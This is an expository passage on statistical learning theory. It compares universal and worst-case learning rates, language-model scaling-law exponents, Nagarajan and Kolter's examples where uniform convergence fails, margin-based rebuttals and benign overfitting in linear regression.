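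Worst-case error can fall much more slowly than the error on any single task. Suppose two hypotheses agree everywhere except on one rare input, which appears with probability ε. The learner mislabels that input until it first appears in the sample and labels it correctly from then on. Its expected error after n examples is ε(1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls exponentially for any fixed ε. But the worst ε changes with n. It is 1/(n + 1), which gives an expected error of about 0.37/n, so the worst-case error falls only like 1/n. At 100 examples, the worst-case expected error is 0.0037, while the expected error for ε = 0.1 is below 3 in a million.

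### One correct rule among a thousand

If one hypothesis in a class of 1,000 is correct and each of the others errs on at least 10% of inputs, a given wrong hypothesis fits 200 random examples with probability at most 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the union bound, the probability that at least one wrong hypothesis fits them all is at most 1,000 times that, or about 7 in 10 million. Otherwise, ERM returns the correct hypothesis and makes no errors.

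The worst-case bound for the same class cannot use the 10% figure, because it must also cover distributions on which some wrong hypothesis is nearly right. At 99% confidence, it limits the error of a hypothesis that fits all 200 examples to (ln 1,000 + ln 100)/200, or about 6%. With 400 examples, this limit halves to about 3%, while the chance that a wrong hypothesis fits them all drops to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶.

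Both calculations apply a union bound to all 1,000 hypotheses at once, which is the simplest proof of uniform convergence. The gap between them therefore comes from taking the worst case over distributions, not from uniform convergence. The worst-case figure is still useful because a learner that doesn't know about the 10% can't tell from the sample that its error is falling at the faster rate, so it can guarantee only the 6%. The single-task bound is also uninformative for n up to 65, where 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ exceeds 1.

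Noise delays the fast curve further without changing its shape. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies predicting numbers between 0 and 1 under squared error. If the best of M functions beats every worse one by at least Δ in expected loss, ERM returns a best function from n examples with probability at least 1 − M·exp(−nΔ²/8). With M = 1,000 and Δ = 0.1, this gives no guarantee until about 5,500 examples, after which the bound on the chance of failure falls exponentially.

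### Exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow

Finite classes always have such a gap between the right hypotheses and the wrong ones. An infinite class may contain wrong hypotheses whose errors come arbitrarily close to zero, and then it is unclear how fast a single curve can fall. Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran, van Handel and Yehudayoff answered this for every class in the realizable setting. They call a class universally learnable at rate R if there is one learner such that, for every realizable distribution, some constants C and c satisfy

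expected true error after n examples ≤ C·R(cn) for all n.

The learner has to be the same for all distributions, but C and c may depend on the distribution. A PAC guarantee requires the same C and c for every distribution.

"A Theory of Universal Learning" proves that the best universal rate of any class with at least three hypotheses is exponential (e⁻ⁿ), linear (1/n) or arbitrarily slow. No class has a best rate of 1/n² or 1/√n, for example. "Arbitrarily slow" means that some learner's error tends to zero on every distribution, but no bound on the speed holds for all of them. For any learner and any rate that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the error stays above a constant multiple of that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

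A game between a learner and an adversary determines which rate applies. In each round, the adversary names an input, the learner predicts its label, and the adversary announces the true label. The adversary may announce any label that keeps all labels so far consistent with some hypothesis in the class. A Littlestone tree gives the adversary a strategy for making every prediction wrong. Each node holds an input, its two branches carry the labels 0 and 1, and each finite path from the root is consistent with some hypothesis in the class. The tree is infinite if every path is infinite. A VC–Littlestone (VCL) tree has the same consistency condition, but a node at level k holds k inputs and has a branch for each of their 2ᵏ labellings, so every path passes through larger and larger shattered sets.

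- Without an infinite Littlestone tree, the best rate is exponential.
- With an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, it is linear.
- With an infinite VCL tree, it is arbitrarily slow.

Threshold rules, which answer 1 from some cut-off upwards and 0 below it, illustrate the first two cases. Suppose the inputs and cut-offs are whole numbers. If the adversary names 100 and announces the label 1, only the finitely many cut-offs up to 100 remain, so that path must end and the class is learnable at an exponential rate. On the real line, the adversary can name the midpoint of the remaining interval forever, and the best rate is 1/n. Intuitively, this is because with n evenly spread inputs, the examples nearest the cut-off are typically about 1/n away from it. Both classes have VC dimension 1, so worst-case theory gives them the same rate. The class of all functions on the whole numbers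 illustrates the third case. It allows every labelling of every finite set, so it has an infinite VCL tree.

The proof builds a learner from a game strategy. If no infinite Littlestone tree exists, the learner has a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes against any adversary, but on random data the last mistake may come very late. Bousquet and colleagues therefore run the strategy on several batches of examples and combine the resulting classifiers. For the linear rate, a similar strategy eventually rules out at least one labelling of every sequence of k inputs, for some k. The class then behaves like one with a VC dimension below k.

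Sometimes the worst-case rate is also the single-task rate. Antos and Lugosi proved in 1998 that, for every d, this is true of some class of VC dimension d. For any learner on that class, there is a fixed distribution on which its expected error exceeds roughly d/(2n) at infinitely many sample sizes n.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends the theorem to the agnostic setting, where the same trees determine the outcome.

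| Class | Best rate, realizable | Best rate, agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | e⁻ⁿ | e⁻ⁿ |
| Infinite, no infinite Littlestone tree | e⁻ⁿ | just short of exponential |
| Infinite Littlestone tree, no infinite VCL tree | 1/n | faster than n^−1/2, by a margin that may be tiny |
| Infinite VCL tree | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

The worst-case agnostic rate is n^−1/2 for every infinite class of finite VC dimension, and the learning curve on any single task falls at least slightly faster. ERM cannot achieve all of this improvement. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) finds that it has only three possible rates, none just short of exponential: e⁻ⁿ, faster than n^−1/2, and arbitrarily slow.

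*Error Exponent in Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hendel and Feder, 2024) shows how much a favourable distribution can help at a given accuracy. In the worst-case bound, the probability that ERM's excess error exceeds δ shrinks like exp(−nδ²/32). Hendel and Feder assume, among other things, that the labels follow a fixed rule and that no hypothesis close to the best one is right on any input where the best one is wrong. The exponent then improves to nδ/4 for small enough δ, the same as in the realizable bound. At δ = 0.05, this exponent is 160 times larger than the worst-case one.

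### Fast learning without a uniform guarantee

The three-way theorem does not use VC dimension, and a class with infinite VC dimension can have the fastest rate. Bousquet and colleagues divide the inputs into blocks, with k inputs in the k-th block. Each hypothesis labels some subset of one block 1 and everything else 0. The blocks grow without limit, so the VC dimension is infinite and no distribution-free guarantee exists. But a learner can predict 0 until it sees its first positive example, which reveals the block and leaves only finitely many hypotheses.

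Uniform convergence does fall short in a variant of this class. Let the k-th block have 2ᵏ inputs, and require each hypothesis to assign the label 1 to at least half of the inputs in its block. The best rate is still exponential. Suppose the correct label is always 0. Hypotheses on increasingly improbable blocks have errors arbitrarily close to zero, so the distribution is realizable, but every hypothesis still mislabels at least half of its block. A bad version of ERM chooses a hypothesis whose block has few inputs in the sample, and Bousquet and colleagues show how to set the block probabilities so that its error falls arbitrarily slowly. The learner that waits for a positive example makes no errors here.

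Because the inputs are countable, uniform convergence holds over this class on each fixed distribution, but it can be arbitrarily slow, so it can't explain the exponential curves. A defender of uniform convergence could still apply it only to the hypotheses that the patient learner returns, which are few on any one distribution.

Høgsgaard and colleagues found a similar split in regression that allows noise. They consider countable classes and all distributions for which some function in the class attains the lowest expected loss. For some such class, no deterministic learner has a better uniform guarantee than always predicting 1/2. At every sample size, each deterministic learner has an expected excess loss of at least 1/4 on some distribution. Yet on every fixed distribution, nearly exponential learning curves are possible. For any function φ(n) that grows without limit but more slowly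 than n, such as n/ln n, there is a learner whose probability of having any excess loss is at most C·exp(−cφ(n)), where C and c depend on the distribution and the class.

A simple strategy shows why such a rate is possible. The learner lists the functions in a fixed order and considers only the first M, where M grows slowly as data arrive. It picks the earliest one whose empirical loss is within a small tolerance of the lowest among them. M eventually reaches the first best function in the list, and the finitely many functions before it are all worse by at least some fixed gap. Once the tolerance is small enough compared with that gap, the learner picks a best function unless the sample is misleading, and a union bound over the M functions limits the probability of a misleading sample. The learner doesn't know the gap, so the tolerance has to keep shrinking, which makes learning slightly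 slower than if the gap were known. Uniform convergence over a slowly growing list thus gives the fast rate, although no useful uniform guarantee holds for the whole problem.

Whether one learner can have both fast curves and the optimal worst-case rate depends on the class. For finite classes, Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that Q-aggregation, which may average several functions instead of choosing one, achieves both exponential curves and the optimal worst-case rate of ln(M)/n. ERM also has exponential curves, but its worst case is of order √(ln(M)/n). For some infinite classes, one learner has exponential curves and another has the optimal uniform guarantee, but no learner has both.

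The example contains a function that is 1/2 everywhere and, for each k, a function that differs from it only at input k, where it is 1. The probability of input k falls exponentially with k. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, and the rarest input in the sample happens to have the label 1 every time it appears. A learner with an exponential curve has to dismiss this as chance. It will then be wrong on another distribution, where that input's label really is always 1. Anyone who needs a guarantee at a particular sample size therefore has good reason to prefer the worst-case learner.

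### Measured curves

Bousquet and colleagues cite experiments by Cohn and Tesauro from 1990 and 1992 in which small networks learned much faster than the worst-case rates from PAC theory. In the MNIST experiments of the previous section, however, test error fell as n^−0.43, close to the agnostic worst-case rate.

Large language models follow power laws with smaller exponents. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, fitted formulas to two sets of training runs. One, called Farseer, has 404 combinations of model size and data, with up to 6.4 billion parameters and 512 billion tokens. The other, their own SK-Grid, has 134 combinations with up to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 billion tokens. The usual formula, known as the Chinchilla law, treats the effects of model size N and number of tokens D as separate:

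loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + L₀

Here L₀ is a floor that more data and larger models cannot lower. The fitted data exponent b was 0.24 on Farseer and 0.31 on SK-Grid.

These numbers depend on the formula. Videau and colleagues found that the additive law makes systematic errors when a model is very large or very small for its data. They raise the sum of the first two terms to a power k, which lets the effects of model size and data interact. This cut the average prediction error on the largest held-out SK-Grid runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. When the model is large enough that its size doesn't matter, the exponent for data is then b × k, or about 0.16 on Farseer and 0.20 on SK-Grid. The fitted floor also dropped, from 0.45 to 0.03 on Farseer. None of the runs came near the floor, so the results cannot distinguish a high floor with a fast decline from a low floor with a slow one.

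| Curve | Exponent | Data needed to halve the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, realizable | 1 | 2 times |
| Worst case, agnostic | 0.5 | 4 times |
| SK-Grid, additive law | 0.31 | about 9 times |
| Farseer, additive law | 0.24 | about 18 times |
| SK-Grid, coupled law | 0.20 | about 35 times |
| Farseer, coupled law | 0.16 | about 76 times |

Measured learning curves can fall faster or more slowly than worst-case rates. Cohn and Tesauro's networks learned faster than the bounds, whereas the loss of language models falls more slowly than n^−1/2. The comparison is rough, because language-model loss measures the probability given to the next token instead of counting mistakes, and neighbouring tokens are not independent. A slow curve also doesn't contradict an upper bound that starts far above it. The power laws measured for language models describe learning at the sample sizes people use,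 and they could not continue forever at a fixed model size. For a bounded loss and a class of finite dimension, uniform convergence makes ERM's excess loss eventually fall at least as fast as n^−1/2.

### Where the exponents come from

Several current theories derive the exponent from the data. In the simplest, a task consists of many separate patterns, and the learner masters each one when it first meets it. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) works out two cases. With K equally common patterns, the error falls like e^(−n/K). If the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to k^−(1+s), with s > 0, the same learner's error follows a power law.

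After n examples, the learner has probably met the patterns with a frequency above about 1/n, which are roughly the first n^(1/(1+s)). The patterns it hasn't met have a total frequency of about n^(−s/(1+s)), which is the remaining error. With s = 1/3 the exponent is 0.25, in the range of the additive fits, and lowering s brings it as close to zero as we like. This is again the class of all functions on the whole numbers, whose rate is arbitrarily slow because the distribution may have an arbitrarily heavy tail of rare patterns.

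*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports evidence for this picture from more than 110 runs, with models of 290 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss on each token drops in steps, at different times for different tokens. When the researchers aligned the tokens' loss curves by when the model learned each token, the curves had nearly the same shape. From that shape and the spread of learning times, they could reproduce how fast the overall loss fell.

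Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent from two measurements on text. The first is how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context grows. Its remaining uncertainty, above a floor, falls like k^−γ with a context of k tokens. The second is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, which goes like k^−β. The derivation has three steps:

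1. With D training tokens, sampling noise in the measured correlations is about D^−1/2.
2. The model can use only correlations stronger than the noise, so its useful context reaches back about D^(1/(2β)) tokens.
3. Putting that length into the first law gives an excess loss of about D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. The learning curves of small transformers matched both predictions within the margins of error over most of the range tested. No distribution-free bound could have predicted the difference between the two exponents, because the same kind of model was trained on both datasets.

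The test has limits. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained language models, although different architectures gave consistent values. The useful context in their experiments was a few tens of tokens, far shorter than in current commercial models. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use the context within reach, and they expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for kernel methods, which learn with fixed features.

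Other theories start from the spectrum of a fixed kernel or the number of dimensions along which the data vary. Researchers also haven't settled whether power-law learning curves require a power law in the data. In 2026, Barkeshli and colleagues observed such curves on synthetic data with no explicit power-law structure, such as random walks on graphs. Liu and colleagues showed in 2025 that they can arise when a network represents many features in the same internal dimensions.

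## A linear classifier trained by gradient descent

The norm bounds for deep networks grew with the training set, but a better description of the hypotheses that training reaches might still give a bound that shrinks. Nagarajan and Kolter asked whether any description could. They took the smallest set of hypotheses that a uniform convergence bound can use, and found learning problems where the bound over that set is close to 100% even though the true error is close to zero. Their main example, which is simple enough to work through by hand, is a linear classifier. It multiplies each input coordinate by a learned weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum.

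### The tightest bound for an algorithm

Fix an algorithm, a distribution and a sample size n, and write h_S for the hypothesis that the algorithm returns on the sample S. A uniform convergence bound may fail with probability δ, so whoever proves it may set aside some unusual samples. Let C be the collection of samples that remain, which must have a probability of at least 1 − δ, and let H_C contain h_S for every S in C and nothing else. The bound is then

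the largest value of |T(h) − E_S(h)| over all S in C and all h in H_C,

where E_S(h) is the share of S that h mislabels. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is the smallest value this can take over all choices of C.

Using a smaller set of hypotheses cannot improve the bound. If h_S is removed for some S in C, the bound no longer covers what the algorithm returns on S, so S must be discarded too. This is the same as choosing a smaller C, and the definition already uses the best C allowed. A bound based on norms or margins covers a larger set of hypotheses, so it cannot be lower.

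The definition compares each hypothesis with every sample in C, not just the one that produced it. Nagarajan and Kolter show why this matters with an artificial learner whose inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The learner returns a rule that is correct everywhere except at −x for each training input x. The rule's empirical error is zero, and so is its true error, because a fresh input almost never coincides with one of those points. But the rule mislabels every example in the mirrored sample S′, which contains −x, correctly labelled, for each training input x.

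C could exclude the mirrored sample of any single hypothesis without becoming less probable, but each hypothesis has a different one. The mirror image of a random sample follows the same distribution as the sample itself, so if δ is below one half, C must contain some sample together with its mirror image. The tightest bound is therefore 100%.

### The example with numbers

The linear example has the same structure but uses an ordinary training method. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal coordinates equal 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, with n the number of training examples. The noise coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 32/D, and carry no information about the label. The weights start at zero, and the algorithm makes one pass of gradient descent with step size 1, adding yx to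 the weights for each example (x, y). The final weights are 2nu on the signal coordinates and, on the noise coordinates, the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the signal part of any input contributes 2nu · 2u = 4 to its score, where a positive score favours the correct label. The weights include each training example's own noise vector, which therefore contributes its squared length, about D × 32/D = 32, to that example's score. The other examples' noise vectors are almost perpendicular to it and add only a random error with standard deviation 32√(n/D), or about 1.

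| Input | Signal | Own noise | Noise of other examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | +32 | ±1 | about 36, right |
| Fresh input | 4 | none | ±1 | about 4, almost always right |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | −32 | ±1 | about −28, wrong |

The classifier mislabels a new input only if the random error exceeds four standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 4 times in 100,000. It also labels all 1,000 training examples correctly. But it mislabels every example in the sample S′, which keeps the signals and labels of the training examples and negates their noise.

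The proof uses the Gaussian's symmetry about zero, which makes S′ exactly as likely as S. Let C be any collection of samples with probability at least 1 − δ. Then S falls outside C with probability at most δ, and so does S′. Nagarajan and Kolter also assume that h_S has a true error above ε with probability at most δ, and show that it classifies any of S′ correctly with probability less than δ. These four probabilities add up to less than 4δ, so if δ is at most 1/4, some sample avoids all four events. For that sample, h_S belongs to H_C, S′ belongs to C, and the true error of h_S differs from its error on S′ by at least 1 − ε.

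For any ε, however small, the generalisation gap is therefore at most ε and the tightest algorithm-dependent bound is at least 1 − ε, provided D is large enough. D must exceed n by a factor that grows only logarithmically with n/δ and 1/ε. The constants in the proof would require more than ten million noise coordinates for 1,000 examples, but the direct calculation shows that a million are enough for a bound of at least 99.99%.

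The equivalence between uniform convergence and PAC learnability still holds, because it concerns learners that must succeed on every distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter sketch a distribution on which no learner could succeed with the hypotheses in H_C. They draw n inputs from the example's distribution and give them the wrong labels. The new distribution is an equal mixture of these mislabelled points and the example's distribution. Some hypothesis in H_C memorises the wrong labels through the noise coordinates and has a true error of at most ε/2. But a learner with n examples misses at least a quarter of the mislabelled points and can only guess their labels, so its error is at least 1/16.

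### Attempts to avoid the result

The usual norm-and-margin bound for linear classifiers is, up to constants, the length of the weight vector times the length of the inputs, divided by the product of the smallest training margin and √n. Here the weight vector has length 190, the inputs have length 5.7, and the smallest margin is about 33, so the bound is about 1. The theorem implies that no finer description of the weights would give a useful two-sided bound, even one that included the exact signal weights and the fact that the noise weights are Gaussian.

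Giving each hypothesis its own bound does not help either, because for most samples S, h_S, the hypothesis the bound must cover, itself fails on the negated sample. Margin bounds also fail. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, for any margin γ, the sum of the share of training examples with margins below γ and the tightest bound cannot stay below one half with the required confidence.

Setting all the noise weights to zero would leave a classifier with only a few weights, for which ordinary bounds work well. But the guarantee would apply to the simplified classifier, not the one that training produced. A later section discusses proofs that use such surrogates.

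PAC-Bayes bounds rest on a two-sided inequality, although they look one-sided. The inequality limits the KL divergence between the average empirical error and the average true error, which is large whenever the two errors are far apart in either direction. It holds for every distribution Q at once, so a Q centred on h_S must also satisfy it on S′, where h_S misclassifies every point.

Nagarajan and Kolter examined the two standard ways of turning such a bound into one for a single classifier. The first adds the change in error that the randomness causes. In their example, this gives a bound of at least about 0.22 − ε, which is far above the true error but not vacuous. The second relies on margins too wide for the randomness to change an answer, and gives a bound of at least about 1 − 3.5ε. Neither result applies to bounds on a randomised network, such as Dziugaite and Roy's 16.1% for MNIST.

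### A flat bound above a steep learning curve

Because u has length 1/√n, the distribution changes with the sample size, so the theorem doesn't describe a learning curve. If D stays fixed, the error in this set-up rises with n, because more examples add more noise to the weights while the signal gets weaker. Nagarajan and Kolter call this increase a minor artefact and describe a modified version in which the error falls.

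The calculation is simpler if we keep the distribution fixed at its values for n = 1,000 and change only the number of training examples. The signal then contributes 0.004n to the score of every input, and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.032√n. Their ratio is √n/8, so the true error falls roughly like exp(−n/128). A training example's own noise still contributes 32 to its score.

| Training examples | True error | Share of the noise-negated sample mislabelled |
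|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16% | 100% |
| 250 | 2.4% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 100% |
| 4,000 | below one in a trillion | 100% |
| 7,000 | negligible | 93% |
| 8,000 | negligible | 50% |
| 10,000 | negligible | 0.6% |

The difference between the last two columns is a lower limit on the tightest two-sided bound. Between 250 and 4,000 examples, the error falls from 2.4% to almost nothing, while the bound stays above 97%. Even if a constant factor could bring the bound down to a sensible size, the bound still wouldn't fall with more examples the way the error does, so it couldn't explain how fast the classifier learns.

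At around 8,000 examples, the signal's contribution reaches 32 and cancels the negated noise. Beyond that point, the negated sample no longer shows that uniform convergence fails, although another sample might. A VC bound based on the million weights would become informative only with well over a million examples.

### Networks with the same flaw

Nagarajan and Kolter proved a similar theorem for a network with infinitely many hidden units and an exponential activation function. The hidden weights are random, and training adjusts only the output weights. A gradient step on an example x with label y changes the output at any other input z by y·exp(‖(x + z)/2‖²), so each training example pushes the outputs at nearby inputs towards its own label. The bad sample here keeps the noise of each training input but reverses its signal and label. The number of input coordinates needs to grow only like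 ln n, so the failure does not require more coordinates than examples.

For a more ordinary network, Nagarajan and Kolter relied on an experiment. The task was again to tell apart points spread evenly over two concentric spheres, this time in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent in batches of 64, with the same stopping rule as in their MNIST experiments. As the number of training points n grew from 4,096 to 65,536, test error fell like n^−0.5.

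They then moved every training point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The new sample is as likely as the original because the points are evenly distributed on both spheres. The network misclassified all of it, even with more than 60,000 points. Each moved point lies only 0.1 from its original position, whereas two random points on the unit sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. Plots showed that the decision boundary bent around the training points far enough to put the moved points on the wrong side.

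The argument did not apply when the outer sphere had radius 2, because the network classified both the test data and the moved points perfectly. The network also gets some of the moved points right if the training set is too large relative to its width or the dimension of the data. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations near the training data. The sphere experiment fits this conjecture but does not establish it for networks trained on photographs or text.

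Nagarajan and Kolter's proofs cover two constructed problems, and their sphere result is an experiment on a third. Later accounts sometimes claim more, such as the May 2026 survey by Leroux and colleagues, which credits them with a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set of models "must be vacuous in deep learning" because such sets contain models that memorise random noise. That explanation comes from the random-label experiments of Zhang, Bengio and colleagues. The linear example doesn't rely on it, since every hypothesis in the set can have a true error below ε.

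Some uniform bounds for neural networks, such as Lei and Xie's path-norm bound and the compression bounds, are not vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter also left open whether uniform convergence might work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

### A good rule that looks bad

The most serious objections to the theorem concern its restriction to two-sided bounds. In the example, a classifier with a tiny true error has an empirical error of 100% on another sample, so a good rule looks bad on that sample. Bartlett and Long (2020) point out in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* that someone who wants to prove that an algorithm does well needs only to show that the opposite case, a bad rule fitting the training data, is unlikely. In their view, the example shows that uniform convergence cannot certify that an algorithm has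 poor accuracy, which people seldom want to prove.

In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) call it "not a particularly concerning failure mode". They also show that a one-sided version of the theorem is impossible. Suppose an algorithm has a true error of at most ε on all but a fraction δ of samples, and let C be the set of samples where this holds. Every h in H_C then has T(h) ≤ ε, and since an empirical error is never negative, T(h) − E_S(h) ≤ ε for every sample S. For the linear classifier with 1,000 training examples, this gives a one-sided bound of about 0.004% instead of 99.99%.

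In the linear example, one-sided uniform convergence holds over a suitable set and implies that the classifier works. But the set is chosen using the fact that the algorithm succeeds, and anyone who can prove that fact doesn't need uniform convergence. Zhou and colleagues accept this, and consider it a matter of viewpoint whether uniform convergence comes first and yields the algorithm's success or follows from it.

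Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged this limitation themselves, but replied that the existing tools all give two-sided bounds and that they know of no easy way to make any of them one-sided. Rademacher complexity, for example, is hard to make one-sided because swapping the two labels leaves the distribution of its random labellings unchanged. The same number therefore limits both how far the true error exceeds the empirical error and how far it falls below it. If the true error can fall below the empirical error by close to 100%, the Rademacher bound has to be large, even if the true error only ever exceeds the empirical error by a tiny amount. Zhou and colleagues agree that existing proofs essentially bound the absolute difference. The theorem is strong evidence against the standard methods of proof, but it does not rule out a one-sided proof by some other method.

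### One set of hypotheses for several distributions

The trivial one-sided bound uses a set of hypotheses that depends on the distribution. In *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022) rule out one-sided bounds by requiring the same set to work for every distribution in a family. For each distribution, the algorithm's output must lie in the set with probability at least 3/4, and the one-sided bound must hold over the set with probability at least 3/4. Their linear family contains a distribution for every possible signal direction, but the proof needs only two, whose signals point in opposite directions.

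In the example with 1,000 training points, suppose the signal is reversed in every input of a sample S from the original distribution, while the noise and the labels stay the same. The result is a typical sample from the distribution with signal −u. A classifier trained on this reversed sample learns the signal weights −2nu and the same noise weights as one trained on S. On S, the signal contributes −4 to its score and the memorised noise contributes +32, so the score is 28 and it labels all of S correctly. On fresh inputs from the original distribution, it scores −4 with a random error of about 1, so it mislabels all but 4 in 100,000.

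The set must contain such classifiers because the algorithm returns them when the signal is −u. The one-sided bound is therefore also at least 99.99%. Here a rule that is almost always wrong fits the training data perfectly, which is what Bartlett and Long said a proof has to exclude.

Glasgow and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that whoever designs a bound usually knows the type of problem but not the true distribution. This seems reasonable, since someone who knows whether the signal is u or −u already knows how to label every input. The requirement still allows proofs that choose the set of hypotheses after seeing the sample, and Glasgow and colleagues gave one.

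### Why nearly the largest margin works

Their guarantee covers every classifier whose margin on the given sample is close to the largest possible. The margin here is the smallest score on any training example when the weight vector has length 1. Choose units in which the signal also has length 1, and let d be the number of coordinates and σ² the variance of each noise coordinate. The outcome depends on

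κ = n / (dσ²),

which is the number of examples times the ratio of the squared lengths of signal and noise. In the gradient-descent example, κ is also the signal's contribution to a training score divided by that of the memorised noise, so it equals 4/32, or 1/8.

For the linear family, one-sided uniform convergence fails when κ is between 0 and 1, provided d exceeds n by a large enough factor. At κ = 1, signal and memorised noise contribute equally. The fixed-distribution calculation reaches this value at 8,000 examples, which is why the negated sample stopped working there.

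When there are many more noise coordinates than examples, a classifier that uses only the signal has a margin of 1, and one that uses only memorised noise has a margin of about 1/√κ. The best combination weights the two in proportion to their margins and has a margin of √(1 + 1/κ). For κ = 1/8, the three margins are 1, about 2.8 and 3.

| Classifier | Margin | Share of the maximum | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
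| Signal only | 1 | 33% | 0 |
| Memorised noise with reversed signal | 2.33 | 78% | nearly 100% |
| Memorised noise only | 2.83 | 94% | 50% |
| Best combination | 3 | 100% | nearly 0 |

A classifier must put some weight on the signal, in the right direction, to get beyond 94% of the maximum margin, so any classifier close enough to the maximum has learned the signal. It has also memorised a lot of noise, but this hardly affects its predictions on fresh inputs, because their noise is almost perpendicular to the noise in the training set. With high probability, every classifier sufficiently close to the maximum margin has a true error of at most about exp(−n/(36dσ⁴)) + exp(−n/8). The constants in this bound are loose. With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the first term is about 0.65, although the classifier in the example errs on only 0.004% of inputs. With sixteen million coordinates,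 the first term falls to about 0.001.

A large margin that is not close to the maximum does not guarantee low error. The classifier with the reversed signal has a margin (1 − κ)/(1 + κ) times the maximum, which is 78% of the maximum here and half of it when κ = 1/3, yet it is wrong almost everywhere. This also limits classical margin bounds on the error, which have the form G/γᵖ for a margin γ and some fixed power p. Such a bound must hold for the reversed classifier, so its value must be close to 100% when the margin is 78% of the maximum. At the maximum margin, the bound can then be no lower than about 78% for p = 1, or 60% for p = 2.

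Penalising large weights would not remove the memorised noise. The noise-only classifier needs a weight vector only about a third as long as the signal-only classifier's to classify the training set with the same margin, so the penalty favours memorising. Glasgow and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data. Overfitting to wrong labels is different, because a suitable penalty can prevent it.

They proved similar results for a two-layer network on a problem that no linear classifier can solve. The signal is one of four vectors, μ₁, −μ₁, μ₂ or −μ₂, where μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular. The first two have the label +1 and the others −1. Each hidden unit computes max(0, z)ʰ for a power h between 1 and 2. One-sided uniform convergence over the family fails for κ below 4. Networks with nearly the largest margin succeed once κ exceeds a lower threshold, which simplifies to 2^(1+2/h) − 4, provided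 the noise variance is small. For h = 1.5 this threshold is about 1.04, so the networks learn when κ is between about 1.04 and 4, although uniform convergence fails there. Below the threshold, some networks with nearly the largest margin do no better than guessing.

At h = 1, the ordinary ReLU, both thresholds equal 4, leaving no range between them. The theorems also require d to be larger than n by a constant factor, whereas MNIST has 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images. Glasgow and colleagues leave open the case of fewer coordinates than examples, although they note that a large network could still overfit enough there for uniform convergence to fail. Gradient descent on the usual losses converges to the maximum margin for linear classifiers, but for networks it may stop at a solution whose margin is well below the maximum, where the guarantee does not apply.

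## Linear regression that fits noise exactly

The labels in the previous section's examples contained no errors. In some linear regression problems with noisy labels, a learner can fit its training data perfectly, including the noise, and still predict almost as well as possible, even though textbooks present fitting noise as a standard cause of bad predictions. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Because the model is simple, they could calculate exactly which forms of uniform convergence fail to explain it.

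In regression the label y is a number, and a linear hypothesis with weights w predicts w·x for an input x. Suppose y = w*·x + noise, where w* is unknown and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². T(w) is now the true loss, the expected squared difference between prediction and label on a fresh example, and E(w) is the average squared difference on the sample. No hypothesis has a true loss below σ². When x has more coordinates than the sample has examples, infinitely many weight vectors usually have E(w) = 0. The minimum-norm interpolator ŵ is the shortest of these vectors, and gradient descent started from zero converges to it.

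### A few useful coordinates and a million junk ones

Zhou and colleagues study a linear regression model with "junk features". The label is a linear function of a few signal coordinates, each with variance 1, plus noise. Another D junk coordinates, each with variance λ/D, have no effect on the label. All coordinates are independent and Gaussian. The running example in this section has 1,000 training points, ten signal coordinates, a million junk coordinates, λ = 30, noise variance σ² = 1 and a true weight vector w* of length 1.

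The junk parts of the training inputs are almost perpendicular to each other, and each has a squared length of about λ. To shift its prediction on one training example by r and leave the others alone, the learner can add r/λ times that example's junk vector to the weights, which adds r²/λ to their squared length. Let w_S be the signal weights and r_i the part of the i-th label that they leave unexplained. The shortest way to fit everything then has squared length

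‖w_S‖² + (r₁² + … + r_n²)/λ

Choosing w_S to minimise this is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty of λ‖w_S‖² on the weights. So the junk coordinates act as an implicit regulariser. If λ is small compared with n, the penalty hardly distorts the signal weights.

On a fresh input, the memorised noise adds a random error with variance about nσ²/D, or 0.001. Error from the ridge regression on the ten signal coordinates adds another 0.010. The lowest possible true loss is 1, so the true loss of ŵ is about 1.011, although its empirical loss is zero.

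### When fitting noise is harmless

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which input distributions allow this. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … its eigenvalues, which are the variances along its principal directions. They define two effective ranks for what remains after removing the k strongest directions:

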